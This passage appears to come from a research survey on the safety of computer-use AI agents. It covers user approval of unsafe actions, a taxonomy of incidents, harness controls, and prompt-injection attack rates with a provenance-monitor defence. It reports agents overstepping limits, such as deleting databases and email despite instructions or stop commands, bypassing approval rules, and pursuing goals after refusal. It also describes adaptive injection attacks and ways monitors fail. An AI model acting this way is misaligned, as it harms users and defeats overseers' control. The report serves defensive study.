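| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
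| The same information, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from organizing it was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, participants approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions, though they had come to the study to judge them. That display also took twice as long to read as a short description, so a harness that uses it for trivial actions may cause the fatigue the display is meant to prevent.

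### Twelve kinds of interaction failure

In laboratory studies, researchers decide when the agent asks the user. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead studied what happened to people when deployed systems failed. They searched 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents by product name, "agentic" tag and words in the title. After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the original reports and kept 695 in which the failure arose between a system and the people using or encountering it.

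In a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents overall. However, all 23 fitted the existing categories.

The researchers identified 12 kinds of failure from the incidents, and one incident could involve several. They also recorded whether the system was acting with high autonomy, meaning it took the lead between the points where a person was involved.

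| Kind of failure | What the user faces | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | Doesn't know that it is an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Can't see what the agent is doing or will do | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
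| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | An error spreads before anyone notices | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop or take over doesn't work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The user can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
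| Accumulated behavioral drift | Behavior moves away from what the user wants | 56 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Old permissions carry over into new activities | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | The user relies on the agent too much | 54 | 5 |

The collection covers much more than computer-use agents. It includes chatbots, voice assistants and a car's driver-assistance system, and 453 of the 695 incidents involved low autonomy. The counts also depend on what journalists and others reported, so they don't measure how common each failure is.

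When users regained control, they generally did so from outside the agent's interface. In one case, the agent OpenClaw began deleting a woman's email in bulk and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she got to her computer and ended the process. In another, an Alexa speaker played loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was away and unable to stop it remotely. Police entered the apartment and unplugged it.

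Wang and colleagues support this finding with a few cases and give no count. The sample is also biased toward it, because news reports rarely cover an agent that stops when the user presses "pause". The finding still shows that the ordinary controls sometimes fail completely, and that a user then needs another way to stop the agent.

### What a harness can enforce

A prohibition in the prompt is text that the model interprets, so the model may still violate it. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The harness runs the tools, so it can enforce limits regardless of the model's output.

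**Narrow permissions**, set in advance, limit the damage an agent can do. In another incident, a coding agent in Cursor used an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains. The token could also delete production data, and the agent erased a database and its backups in about nine seconds. No user could have reacted in time, but a token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion. An agent also needs its own permissions. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and caused an outage of about 13 hours.

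Sandboxing works well for editing files and running code. It helps less with booking a hotel or sending an email, because these actions have to reach the outside world to be useful.

**Blocking irreversible calls** should be handled by a hook, like the anti-loop hook in the budget task. This is easier for named tools than for clicks. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of how such agents receive and use authority, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a click is a low-level action that means little by itself but can confirm something destructive. A hook can identify a call to `delete_file` by its name, but it needs information about what is on the screen to identify a click that will submit a payment. Commands are easier to inspect and log, but a single command can do far more than a single click.

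A pause button should stop the harness from running further calls rather than send the model another message. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems and distinguished interrupting an agent from taking over its work directly. They note that designers must also decide whether to abort, finish or roll back an action already in progress. Some systems also have a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on sensitive sites such as banks, but a user who is present may not be paying attention.

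Few studies measure the effect of fixed rules. The most detailed figures come from *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a harness at the telecommunications company ZTE for preparing business documents in workflows of more than 200 steps. The harness allows only declared moves from one stage to the next. At the end of each activity, a gate mechanically checks the output for requirements such as the necessary files and a minimum length, and sends failed work back a limited number of times. The agent can write only to permitted locations, so it can produce documents but cannot change the rules that govern it.

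The researchers kept the model the same and ran 120 cases 13 times in each version of the harness.

| Version | Cases completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with a long prompt | 50% | 440 minutes |
| With gates, stored state and controlled stages | 75% | 250 minutes |
| With better retrieval of information | 60% | 400 minutes |
| With both sets of changes | 90% | 170 minutes |
| Longer prompt and more retries, using as much computation as both sets of changes | 60% | 415 minutes |

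The gates and controls raised completion by 25 points without a better model, and extra computation alone did not achieve this. But the experiment measured finished work, not how many harmful actions the harness prevented, and the agent worked on documents instead of operating a screen.

A review rule helps only if it specifies something to check. Before ZTE introduced the new harness, seven of its 12 review-rule files were empty, so the work they covered passed automatically.

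### What rules cannot settle

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the user didn't want. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A hook that requires the user to confirm purchases would have caught this. But it would also interrupt users who wanted the eggs delivered, because it can't distinguish them from users who wanted only a list of prices.

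Broader rules have the same problem. In Yan's study, the categories for spending, sending and deleting each included some actions that the day's tasks required and some that they didn't, so "allow" would have let the unneeded actions run and "never" would have blocked the useful ones. This only partly explains why people chose "ask". Every action that read private information was unrequested, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for that category.

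A refusal can also be ambiguous. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents often look for another route after a user denies permission. This helps if the user objected only to the method, such as opening a sensitive file, but if the user objected to the goal, the agent oversteps by pursuing it at all, even if it doesn't take the specific action the user refused.

Applying a rule can require a model's judgment, because outside services describe their tools in their own words. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 sort MCP tools into categories of action and then simulated "never" rules. The system let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The tool descriptions were ordinary ones, not written to deceive the model.

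### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text on a page or in a tool result that redirects the agent. It can work because the model receives the user's request together with the material the agent reads, and may treat part of that material as an instruction. A computer-use agent is especially exposed because it reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote.

Measured attack success rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries, so a low rate against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of safety. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 3.13% of attempts against computer-use agents succeeded. The rate was 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed text and then with up to 64 attempts per task that adapted to the agent's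 responses. Fixed text succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. Adapted text succeeded on 31% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, 65% with GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% with the other five agents.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. The adapted attacks succeeded on 8% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and 29% with GPT-5.5 when the goal was to make the agent change something in an application, not just give a false answer.

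Small models and slightly larger ones are vulnerable to attack. In *IterInject* (2026), adaptive attacks on tool-calling agents succeeded in 162 of 248 cases with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with five before the attack text was adapted. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tested agents on Android apps without safety instructions in the prompt. Attacks succeeded in 44.3% of 106 cases with GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model specialized for operating screens and just above this report's size range.

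However, a model's size is a poor predictor of its vulnerability. In the *IterInject* tests, 86 attacks succeeded against GLM-5.1 and 237 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models are larger than Qwen3.5-27B, whose count fell between theirs. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that all five phone agents it tested were vulnerable, and that attack success varied more with the attacker's aim and the app than with the model. Text that resembled ordinary guidance, such as a request to wait, was among the most effective, so a model that follows instructions well isn't necessarily safer.

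Large models can also cross boundaries without an attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security exercises, after a misconfiguration left a test environment that was meant to be isolated connected to the internet. The company found that the models' reasoning was biased and their actions reckless, but believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

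A harness can reduce the harm from injection even when the model follows the injected instructions. Hossain and colleagues tested this kind of defense with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A monitor records each tool call and tracks which sources the agent used to make each file. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor compares the combined effect of the calls with the user's stated restrictions. In the invoice example, it would find that the attachment came from the full rows, although the user had allowed only totals. The harness blocks the action if it would break a restriction or if the monitor has too little evidence to tell.

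Each model made 120 runs with an attack and 120 without, both with the defense and without it.

| Model | Defense | Unauthorised actions carried out | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The models proposed as many unsafe actions with the defense on as with it off, so the whole improvement came from the harness. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks with the defense on. The monitor added about 24 milliseconds per check and made no extra language model calls.

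The protection depends on the user having stated the restriction and on the monitor seeing everything the agent does. When Hossain and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defense, Llama carried out 12 unauthorised actions instead of 6. When they hid some events from the monitor, unauthorised actions rose only to 8, but the harness blocked so much that legitimate completion fell to 76.7%. These agents worked through tools, which leave a clear record, whereas an agent that reads figures on one screen and types them into another leaves much less for a monitor to follow.
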